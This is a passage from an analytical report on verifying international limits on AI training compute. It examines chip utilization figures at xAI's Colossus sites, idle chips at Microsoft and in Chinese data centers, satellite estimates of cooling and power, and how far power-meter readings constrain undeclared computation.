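Tom's Hardware, drawing on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, attributes the low utilization to mixed hardware. Colossus 1 combined roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (the same processor with more memory) and 20,000 newer GB200s, because xAI had installed chips as supply allowed. In a shared training job, the GB200s would have to wait for the older chips.

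Mixing chip types does lower utilization, but by too little to be the main cause of the figure. A GB200's 16-bit peak is about 2.5 times an H100's, so the whole cluster equals about 250,000 H100s. If every GB200 slowed to an H100's pace, the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s and lose 12 percent of its capacity. That would reduce an MFU of 40 percent to 35 percent. xAI could also have avoided the loss by giving the newer chips separate jobs. A verifier can make this kind of check from a list of chips alone.

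The way researchers work probably matters more. The Information describes training as "bursty", with chip use rising sharply during an experiment, then falling while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. Another team could use the chips in the meantime, but only if it has a suitable job ready. Debugging also leaves chips idle, because engineers often hold on to them while they look for the fault.

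*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which Denain and Wu (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI, also lists failed jobs and waiting between runs among the reasons research gets less out of each chip than a final training run does. For their own estimates, Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in an appendix, so an operator could claim any figure from 1 to 20 percent and stay within at least one of the two ranges. All of these ranges are assumptions, and the disagreement between the two for reinforcement learning shows how little outsiders know about its MFU.

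Serving customers also leaves chips unused at times, because demand can vary a lot over the day. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran short of chips when European and American users were both at work. Anthropic made usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more against subscribers' limits, so that some would shift their work to quieter hours. The Information still considers utilization less of a problem in inference, because developers can run finished models more predictably.

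An operator that instead buys enough chips for the busiest hours will have too many for the rest of the day. If demand is at its peak for six hours and at half that level for the other 18, the service needs only 62.5 percent of its chip-hours. Utilization should then dip at about the same time every night. A verifier could compare utilization with the number of requests customers sent, since a hidden job that ran in the quiet hours would fill in the dip.

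Together, these causes can reduce utilization to 11 percent without any single major failure. The shares and utilization rates in the following table are invented, but none is extreme. The last column is the product of the first two numbers in each row.

| Use of the fleet | Share of available chip-hours | MFU | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Experiments and debugging | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
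| Reinforcement learning | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Serving customers | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| No work | 20% | none | 0% |
| Whole fleet | 100% | | 11.0% |

The company in this example could truthfully publish an MFU of 40 percent for its main model and still have a fleet average of 11 percent. The row for experiments would worry a verifier most, because it may cover thousands of short jobs, few of which resemble any published run. If the experiments ran at 20 percent utilization but the operator reported 10, they would have needed only half the declared chip-hours. On 500,000 chips, that would free 63 million chip-hours a month. If the chips were all H100s, a hidden run at 40 percent utilization could use those hours to perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the computation Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

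### How much of a fleet's work goes into released models

Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that a verifier could not explain most of a fleet's work by adding up the models the operator has released. They compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind the companies' released models.

| Company | Research computing spending | Share spent on final training runs |
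|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, models that the companies never released, and similar uses. The table covers only research and development, so it excludes serving customers.

The percentages are rough estimates. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock market filings. They estimated each final run's chip-hours from its FLOP and an assumed MFU, then multiplied by an assumed rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Halving the assumed MFU would double the estimated share. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent,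 with a range of 6 to 24 percent.

The shares also measure spending, which buys chip-hours, but a verifier may care more about operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because they use chips more efficiently than experiments do. If a final run took 10 percent of the chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, and the rest of research ran at 10 percent utilization, the final run would account for 31 percent of the operations. The other 69 percent of the operations and 90 percent of the chip-hours would still need an explanation.

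Public estimates of individual models can mislead a verifier too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such estimates have typically been too high for his company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that this total includes reinforcement learning. One reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

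At 40 percent utilization, training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million H100 chip-hours, or a fifth of what 500,000 chips supply in a month. If outsiders had estimated that model's training compute at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an operator that declared the true amount would seem to be omitting 140 million chip-hours. A dishonest operator could instead declare the outsiders' figure, look credible, and have those 140 million chip-hours free for something else. A verifier therefore shouldn't check declared training compute against public estimates unless the developer has published enough to recalculate them.

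backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation, because smaller, unmonitored groups of chips could become dangerous sooner than expected. The same reasoning applies inside a declared cluster. The less computation a leading model needs, the smaller the unexplained remainder in which an operator could hide one. Even at 11 percent utilization, 500,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

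### Colossus under new users

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists this capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 NVIDIA chips, available within the month to serve Claude's paying subscribers. Anthropic also dropped its peak-hour restrictions for many of these subscribers. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported the deal the same day and took the chip count from Anthropic's statement.

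Tom's Hardware, again citing Mirae, reports that xAI had already moved its main training work to a newer site, Colossus 2, and that Colossus 1 is better suited to inference, because chips that answer separate requests don't have to keep pace with each other as they do in training. If so, the same building went from training one company's models to serving another's within weeks. The chips' serial numbers and rack positions need not have changed, so an inspector who only counted hardware could have missed the switch.

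Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, that Google was also renting chips from SpaceX. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, points to a short exit clause that could undo the arrangement, so the capacity may change hands again.

A verifier can rely on an idle claim for only a limited time. Colossus 1 has about 5.3 million chip-hours available a day, roughly twice what DeepSeek declared for all of V3's pre-training. If all its chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilization, they would perform 10^26 operations in a little under two weeks. An operator could truthfully declare them idle on the first of the month and finish a large run before the next monthly declaration was due. This assumes that one job could use all the chips efficiently, which Mirae's analysts doubt for Colossus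 1, but running several smaller jobs would avoid most of the problem.

Leases can also change a utilization figure without any change in the work. If xAI's 11 percent applied to all 500,000 chips, and the company fitted the same work onto the 280,000 that remained after the Anthropic deal, its MFU would rise to about 20 percent without any engineering improvement. A growing fleet can make utilization look too low. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that the fleet would reach about 1.44 million chips. If the additional chips arrived at an even pace over the last quarter, the fleet would average 1.11 million chips during that quarter. Dividing the quarter's work by the final count would then make utilization look 23 percent lower than it was. Compute accounting therefore needs the dates when each batch of chips entered service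 and when a different company controlled it.

When chips can be rented out, leaving them idle for long is expensive, which gives a verifier another way to judge claims of idleness. Mirae's analysts estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per chip-hour, though the actual terms aren't public. At those rates, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a month would forgo around $200 million. Musk evidently cared about the cost, since Udinmwen reports that he threatened to fire engineers for "wasting GPUs". If a company left that many chips idle for a year while customers were offering to rent them, a verifier should expect a good explanation. But a state might not care about the lost rent, and a company may be unable to lease its chips for legal or security reasons.

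### What a very low figure can prove

A verifier that treated utilization below 20 percent as a sign of cheating would have accused xAI, and NVIDIA's own clusters would have been close to that threshold. The evidence for the xAI figure is reasonably good. It became public through an unnamed source, and nobody outside the company has measured the chips, but xAI had no agreement to evade and strong commercial reasons to look efficient. Utilization can be this low even at a well-funded company with skilled engineers and up-to-date hardware, so a verifier couldn't reject the same figure in a declaration as implausible.

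A verifier should not simply accept a claim of low utilization. On 500,000 H100s, the difference between 11 and 40 percent utilization is about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP a month, nearly ten times the computation used to train Llama 3 405B. An honest operator can have low utilization by accident, so a dishonest one could claim it to hide computation. The verifier would have to ask for job logs, power readings and tests on the chips themselves, and should ask for more evidence when the fleet is larger.

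Records that companies make for other purposes can help verifiers, because an operator would have to keep a false story consistent across all of them. An internal memo that sets a utilization target is useful if it predates any agreement. Its author wanted engineers to do better and had little reason to invent idle chips for an inspector, although managers sometimes exaggerate a problem to get it fixed. Once operators know that verifiers read such memos, they could easily write some with low figures. A strict target could also tempt staff to keep chips busy with low-value work, which would make utilization look better without making the declared work more useful.

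Investor filings are harder to falsify because companies risk legal penalties for misleading investors. But the filings report money, and converting it into chip-hours is imprecise. At Denain and Wu's assumed rents, Z.ai's $216 million would have bought between 72 million and 144 million chip-hours. The spending figure also excludes the hardware Z.ai owned. A verifier could use such a filing to catch an operator that declared only a tenth of the chip-hours it had paid for, but probably not one that declared four-fifths of them.

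A tenant that leases chips has its own reason to check that it receives the ones it pays for. The contract and invoices should show how many chips the operator handed over and when. These records would expose an operator that declared the same chips idle, but they wouldn't show what the tenant ran on them.

These records show little about how a company divides its chips between research, training and customers. Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates its own computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor this allocation and other measures with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If the evaluators can also see the underlying job records, they could check the part of a fleet's work that never results in a released model.

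## Chips installed without enough power, cooling or customers

xAI's 11 percent utilization concerned chips that could at least run. Other chips do nothing because their site lacks electricity or cooling, or because nobody wants to use them. An operator could make the same idle claim in each case, but outsiders can check a missing power supply much more easily than a missing customer, and the chips would take very different times to start work.

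### Colossus 2's announced gigawatt

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, was operating, and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. xAI advertised 550,000 chips there from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Two days later, Epoch AI published an analysis of satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling. It said Epoch considered this too little to run 550,000 chips at full power even in winter, and expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

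Musk's figures imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. At that rate, 350 megawatts of cooling would have been enough for about 192,000 chips, or 35 percent of the 550,000. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, lists 210 megawatts for about 110,000 GB200s at the site, or 1.9 kilowatts each. With the 14 percent that Epoch adds for other computing equipment, the cooling would have been enough for about 161,000 chips, or 29 percent.

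Most of the rest of the 550,000 chips had probably not arrived, so they were probably not sitting idle in the building. SpaceX's filing, which dates from months after Musk's announcement, describes a first cluster of 110,000 chips, a second of the same size, and an expansion of at least 220,000 that was still to come, for a total of at least 440,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now estimates that only the first cluster was running in January, with 239 megawatts of computing equipment. A verifier who had accepted the announcement as a declaration would have listed the other 440,000 of the announced chips as idle in Memphis without anyone having seen them. Under an agreement, an operator could use such a declaration to hide chips that were working somewhere else.

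Epoch rates the chips that did run in January as equal to 278,000 H100s, about the same as the 276,000 that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives for all of xAI's first site.

SpaceX also publishes its Nameplate Compute Draw, which is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each one needs. It was 1.0 gigawatt for both sites together on 31 March 2026, and SpaceX warns investors that it does not represent actual power consumption or utilization. Colossus 1 accounts for a little over 300 megawatts of the total, and the first two clusters at Colossus 2 account for 430 megawatts. The remaining power, roughly 250 megawatts, may be for chips that workers had installed for the next expansion but not yet switched on, perhaps 135,000 of them. If so, the chips missing in January had been installed by March but were idle.

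### How cooling and power supply limit a site

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more chips for long than it can both power and cool. The smallest of three quantities sets the limit:

$$P_{\text{IT}} \le \min\left(N p,\ \frac{C}{c},\ \frac{S}{\text{PUE}}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power the computing equipment can draw, $N$ is the number of chips, and $p$ is the power per chip, including its share of servers and network. $C$ is the cooling capacity, and $c$ is an allowance for heat from other equipment. $S$ is the electricity supply, and PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment.

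Outsiders can estimate $C$ because the largest parts of a cooling system usually stand outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes counting the cooling units in an image, measuring their fans and floor area, and converting these into megawatts with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity.

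The method is usually less precise than that. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2 in January, that gives a range of 250 to 490 megawatts, enough to power 21 to 41 percent of the advertised chips. The evidence against the announcement was still strong, because even at double the estimated capacity, about two fifths of the chips could not have run at full power.

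Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause larger errors in power estimates. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was clearly unrealistic. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

Outsiders can also find evidence of the electricity supply $S$. A site that uses the grid needs a substation, where transformers lower the grid's voltage, and a site that makes its own power needs generators and normally an air-quality permit. Colossus 2 relied on gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. In mid-May 2026, the data firm Cleanview estimated from satellite images that 59 turbines there could supply about 1.3 gigawatts. Dividing that figure by 1.4, the PUE that Epoch assumes for most companies,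 gives about 930 megawatts for computing.

Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators totaling 1.2 gigawatts in March, but Cleanview found in mid-May that the company had installed none of them. Adding the permitted generators to the turbines already running would have nearly doubled the apparent supply. Batteries can also make the supply look larger than it is. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* counts 720 Tesla battery units at the Memphis site in a July image. These can cover a short peak in demand, but over a month they can't deliver more energy than the site put into them.

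By June, Epoch's estimates of the three limits were close together: 946 megawatts from SpaceX's chip figures, about 850 from cooling and about 900 from power generation. The site's capacity had roughly quadrupled since January, and it came close to a gigawatt about a month later than Epoch had predicted. Epoch expects about 1.5 gigawatts by February 2027, when a third building should be ready, though some of the cooling may have to come from mobile units.

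The site has since gained a grid connection of uncertain size. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional public power company, approved a request for more than 100 megawatts in August, and that Musk said in November the new connection would provide almost a gigawatt. A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026), said on 2 December that the authority had confirmed the connection, but it attributed the gigawatt figure to Musk. If the turbines stay and Musk's figure is right, electricity will no longer be the tightest limit, and a verifier would have to monitor cooling instead.

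A physical limit like this changes slowly compared with software, but xAI changed it in a few months. SpaceX says the second cluster at Colossus 2 came online in 64 days. The images Epoch lists from the first half of 2026 are 83 and 70 days apart, so 110,000 chips could have started up between two of them. Some of the turbines were on trailers, and an operator could bring in more of these faster than it could build a power plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. This seems right, since a verifier would at least want more frequent images and notice of new equipment.

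Images also can't show whether an operator uses the capacity it has built. In September 2025 Epoch counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. That limit can disprove a claim that the site was running at a gigawatt, but not a claim that its chips were idle. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, xAI still had to raise the money for the chips that would fill the site.

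### Microsoft's chips in storage

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) gives the full statement, in which he blames a lack of power and of "warm shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains as empty buildings that already have power and water. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* interprets his remark as referring to some of the chips in stock. Nadella did not say how many chips were affected or name a site.

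Nadella was arguing that the industry did not have too much computing capacity, so he had a reason to blame idle chips on a lack of power. That explanation suggests strong demand, whereas a lack of customers would alarm investors. But he also had little reason to invent a problem that made his company look badly organized. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* called it an embarrassing shortcoming. His statement is good evidence that even a very rich operator can own chips it can't switch on, but it doesn't show how many chips are affected.

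Under an agreement, chips in storage would be harder to monitor than an unfinished data center, because satellites and power meters cannot count boxes in a warehouse. The chips could also be moved to a site that has the power or cooling the operator's buildings lack. Each GB200 needs about 2.2 kilowatts, including all its associated equipment, so 10,000 would need only 22 megawatts. Epoch acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. At 40 percent utilization, those 10,000 chips could in about six weeks perform as much computation as Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

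Moving chips can take only a few months if a suitable building is ready. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates three months between the completion of a building and a full set of working servers at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Building from scratch takes much longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch tracks. A verifier assessing Microsoft's explanation would therefore need a list of every building that could take the chips, including those owned by other companies.

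### Use rates in China's data centers

Many of China's new data centers have power and cooling but too few customers. A JPMorgan report includes an estimate that up to 80 percent of the country's data centers may be idle. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, objects that this figure mixes ordinary web hosting, cloud services and supercomputers with centers built for AI. It also lists five things that people in the industry mean by utilization: the share of cabinet space that holds equipment, the share of equipment that is switched on, how heavily the chips are loaded, the share of a training job's time that is productive, and the share of capacity that earns money.

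*全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports survey figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, and an estimate from the server maker Inspur. Another Huxiu article, *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), adds an estimate from a manager at Tencent Cloud.

| Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 80% idle (JPMorgan) | Data centers of all kinds, with no stated definition of idle |
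| 20–30% used (Reuters' sources) | Some data centers, with no stated definition |
| 36.8% used in 2025 (CAICT) | Chip-hours used, divided by chip-hours supplied |
| About 30% used (Inspur) | Average use of AI centers, with no stated method |
| Below 30% used (Tencent Cloud) | A speed factor of 0.6 times a load factor of 0.5 |
| Below 20% filled (one new site in the west) | Cabinet space that holds equipment |

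CAICT's figure is the most useful to a verifier because CAICT also reports the quantities behind the percentage. Chinese AI centers supplied 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, leaving 2.4 billion unused. The ratio of used to supplied chip-hours corresponds to $r$, the share of time in which chips run, and does not measure how efficiently they ran.

The survey probably doesn't cover the whole country either. Its supply of 3.8 billion chip-hours equals about 434,000 chips available all year. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official national capacity of 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is a quadrillion operations per second). If all 434,000 chips were as fast as an H100 on 16-bit work, they would supply about 27 percent of that total, and most Chinese-made chips are slower. Growth in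 capacity during the year explains part of the gap, but the survey still seems to leave out a lot of chips. If it omits the clusters that large technology companies run for themselves, the true national use rate could be well above 36.8 percent. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no cards in his company's cloud are idle.

Tencent Cloud's figure looks like the product of $r$ and $u$ in the formula for achieved throughput, but its speed factor of 0.6 can't be an ordinary MFU, because an average of 60 percent across China's AI centers would exceed the 41 percent that Meta reached with Llama 3. If the centers' real MFU were 30 percent and their chips ran half the time, they would use 15 percent of installed capacity, half of what Tencent Cloud's figure suggests.

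Empty cabinets contain no chips, so a verifier counting idle chips should exclude them. 观察者网 cites a center for about 1,000 chips in a western city where less than half the cabinet space held equipment and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used. Multiplying the two figures puts use below 15 percent of planned capacity, but only the 30 percent figure measures use of the installed servers.

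### Why the centers lack customers

Local governments wanted AI centers for reasons that had little to do with demand. According to 虎嗅网, their superiors judged them on investment, number of cabinets and peak computing rate, while potential customers cared about the price of a chip-hour and the cost of running models. Construction grants and vouchers for computing time attracted investors who knew little about the business. In 2024 there were 458 calls for bids related to AI centers, and one county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan center.

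Reuters' sources, as 观察者网 summarizes them, also blamed the unused capacity on centers being far from their likely users and on mixtures of chips and software that operators could not easily schedule together. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) likewise cites software incompatibility, and reports that the unused capacity is among weaker chips while advanced ones are scarce. 观察者网 adds that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can do less useful work than a well-tuned one of 200. Some of these chips are therefore idle because they would be inefficient to use, and an operator could honestly describe the same hardware as both idle and inefficient.

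China's government responded in 2025 by planning a national network through which centers could sell surplus computing capacity. 虎嗅网 reports that by July 2026 the network connected about 70 percent of the country's AI computing capacity, and planners had restricted new large centers. Even so, more than 500 AI centers were in use by June 2026, and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction. Total capacity had reached 2.45 million petaFLOP/s, over 50 percent more than six months earlier. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties competing for new data centers, some of them successfully against major cities.

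Demand has also grown, with Chinese AI services going from about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. 虎嗅网 reports utilization rates of 90 to 95 percent at leading platforms and 20 to 30 percent at many small and medium centers. In November a telecommunications executive told a Shanghai conference that surplus and shortage existed at the same time, with mismatches by chip model, time of day and region (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the belief that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption. They track more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, and note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. When the total is that uncertain, a national utilization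 rate can't be of much use to a verifier, who would need a figure for each site.

### How soon the chips could start work

The three cases differ most in what an operator would have to do before its unused chips could compute anything.

| Case | What was missing | What outsiders can see | Time before the chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, January 2026 | Cooling, power and probably most of the chips | Cooling units, turbines, permits | Two to three months for each 110,000 chips |
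| Microsoft, late 2025 | Buildings with power | Very little without access to the warehouse | About three months with a building ready, one to 3.6 years without |
| Chinese AI centers, 2025–2026 | Customers | Very little, since the building is complete | Hours or days |

A data center that lacks only customers can start work without further construction, and its chips may already be on. From above, it looks much like a busy one. Epoch's researchers judged that buildings at Huawei's Inner Mongolia site were operating partly because they saw water vapor over the cooling towers and blurred colors where fans were turning. Those signs show that a cooling system is on, but they would reveal little about whether a third of the chips or all of them were in use.

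The idle chips in the Chinese case are scattered and often slow, which helps a verifier because they are harder to use for a large training run. A center with 1,000 chips as fast as DeepSeek's H800s would need 111 days to supply the chip-hours of V3's pre-training, and with chips a third as fast it would need most of a year. The national network could help an operator spread many small jobs over several centers, but it would help much less with one large training run, because the chips must exchange results many times in every step. The network might also help a verifier, because a platform that sells chip-hours has to record who bought them.

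These delays add to breakout time, the time unused chips would need to reach a prohibited amount of computation. At 40 percent utilization, 110,000 GB200s would take about 11 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the chips lack only customers, those 11 days are the total warning time. Construction would account for most of the warning time if the operator had to build the cooling first.

### Reasons to misreport use

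The people who gave the figures in these cases had reasons to overstate capacity, and none of them was an operator trying to satisfy an arms inspector. Musk gained from announcing a gigawatt early because customers, investors and engineers favor the company with the biggest cluster. Chinese local governments gained from a high peak rate whether or not anyone used the capacity. When capacity is overstated, honest use looks low, as if some of the chips were idle.

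People who report low use can have motives too. Tencent Cloud competes with the small centers that its manager described as inefficient. The centers might claim low use to get subsidies, but planners now want to merge or restrict weak centers, so managers also have a reason to report high use. A center and its customer could also invent work to collect vouchers that pay for computing time.

An agreement to limit computation would reverse some of these motives. A government that had boasted of its AI capacity would want to declare few chips, and an operator running a secret job would want its busy chips to look unsold. Yet the managers of a local center might still tell their superiors that business was good. A verifier that saw those reports would have a fair chance of finding the contradiction if it first learned whether the managers had counted cabinets, chip-hours or operations.

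## What power draw shows about computation, measured on an A100

A data center full of idle chips looks much like a busy one from above, but its electricity meter should read lower. A verifier can also fit its own meter to a power cable, without relying on any chip or software that the operator controls. It would be convenient if the verifier could then convert the reading into a number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well this works on NVIDIA's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. They start from the relation

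$$\text{power} = e \times F + P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $e$ is the energy each one takes, and $P_0$ is the overhead, the power that the equipment draws whether or not it computes. A meter gives only the total on the left. The same reading can come from many operations that take little energy or from fewer that take more, and the verifier also has to estimate how much of it is overhead.

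### Why operations differ in energy

A chip computes by switching tiny circuits, and each switch moves a little electric charge. The energy per operation is

$$e = \alpha \times \frac{C}{n} \times V^2$$

where $C$ is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), $\alpha$ the share of it that switches in a clock cycle, $n$ the number of operations per cycle, and $V$ the voltage. Clock speed doesn't appear, because a faster clock performs more operations per second without changing the energy of each one. It matters indirectly, though, since a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

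Kimpson and colleagues measured one matrix multiplication in 60 versions, combining five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. Changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Changing the data altered it by a factor of 1.88, because a matrix of zeros switches fewer circuits than one whose bits keep changing. Changing the memory arrangement altered it by only 4 percent, but this kind of multiplication reuses each number many times. The effect would probably be much larger in work that constantly fetches data from main memory, which takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. The researchers couldn't control their machine's voltage, so they assume from chip physics that it adds a factor of about 1.5.

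The table converts some of the results into operations per kilowatt-hour. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The figures include the baseline power of a chip that is busy throughout.

| Work on the A100 | Picojoules per operation | Operations per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, most demanding data | 19.5 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| 16-bit, most demanding data | 2.19 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit, least demanding data | 1.10 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
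| 8-bit, all zeros | 0.786 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

A verifier who estimated computation from power draw without knowing the number format could be wrong by a factor of 25. Knowing that the work was in 16-bit format would reduce the possible error to a factor of two, which is still the difference between 20 and 40 percent utilization.

Software updates can also change the conversion. NVIDIA reports that its power management software improved performance per watt by about 1.5 times on GB200 systems serving a language model. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* describes a gain of up to five times in one month for another model, DeepSeek V4. These figures are based on tokens rather than operations, so some of the gain may come from needing fewer operations per token. Either way, a verifier who worked out a site's usual output per kilowatt-hour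 in spring could not assume it still held in summer.

### High power with little useful work

Chips can draw a lot of power for innocent reasons while doing little computation. In a job that Lei and colleagues recorded on an NVIDIA L40S, the chip drew about 110 watts during pauses of around ten seconds, and dropped to 35 watts only when the program ended. They suspect that the chip's power controls keep the clock fast so that work can resume without delay. Chips serving live requests at their university spent 61 percent of their loaded time in such pauses, which used 48 percent of the energy. In training jobs, the pauses took 13 percent of the time and 6 percent of the energy. The same can happen when chips wait for each other, restart after a failure, or run inference limited by memory speed.

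Lei and colleagues also found that nearly the same work can take very different amounts of energy. They replayed a record of coding requests on eight chips, first spreading the requests evenly and then concentrating them on fewer chips. Concentrating them cut total energy to 56 percent of what the even spread used, while average utilization hardly changed. Responses became much slower, however, so an operator could have a good commercial reason to spread requests evenly despite the higher energy use.

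Some operators may even have a reason to waste power deliberately. The chips in a large training job compute and pause together, so the whole site's demand can rise and fall within a fraction of a second. Most electrical equipment isn't built for such swings. In Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), Drew Baglino, founder of Heron Power Electronics, says that AI can push a site's power use as much as 50 percent above its design capacity, so a one-gigawatt site might draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second. Baglino's company is developing equipment to manage these swings, so he has a financial interest in the problem.

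One remedy is a dummy load, in which chips perform pointless calculations during the pauses to keep demand steady. These chips are still executing operations, so their power draw can resemble that of productive work. An honest operator would need to declare dummy loads separately, along with the program that generates them and the times when it runs. Batteries can also smooth demand, without extra computation, so as operators install more of them, a verifier should expect a better explanation for large dummy loads.

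NVIDIA has published a breakdown of where a site's power goes, which attracted press coverage in October 2026. It divides the 100 megawatts supplied to a representative AI data center as follows:

| Use | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Facility overhead | 20 |
| Losses in the racks | 10 |
| Failures, restarts and saving progress | 10 |
| Left for AI work | 60 |

A verifier who attributed all 100 megawatts to AI work would overestimate the power used for it by two thirds. Even the remaining 60 megawatts include power drawn while chips wait for data or for other chips, so they don't imply 60 percent utilization. The first deduction is plausible, since it implies a PUE of 1.25, somewhat better than the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most companies. The deduction for failures is harder to interpret. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) describes failures and restarts as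 consuming 10 percent of the power, but NVIDIA describes that power only as unavailable for AI work. The whole breakdown is a planning example, not a measurement of a real site. NVIDIA offers software to reduce such losses, so it benefits if they look large.

NVIDIA's estimate of how much computation 100 megawatts can support is even less useful for checking a declaration. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports that NVIDIA expects 40,000 Rubin chips to deliver up to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 4-bit training with that much power. This works out to 35 quadrillion FLOP/s per chip, which is exactly the published peak. The estimate therefore describes installed capacity, and Tom's Hardware expects real work to achieve much less.

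### How much computation a reading leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues turn these uncertainties into a limit on undeclared work. They assume that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran, in the declared number format. They then calculate how many additional operations could have run without raising total energy above what the declared work might have needed. This number, as a fraction of what the chip could have done at peak in the declared format, is

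$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,s\,h + b,\ (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the declared hardware utilization, the operations executed for the declared work divided by what the chip could have performed at peak over the whole period. The other three quantities are

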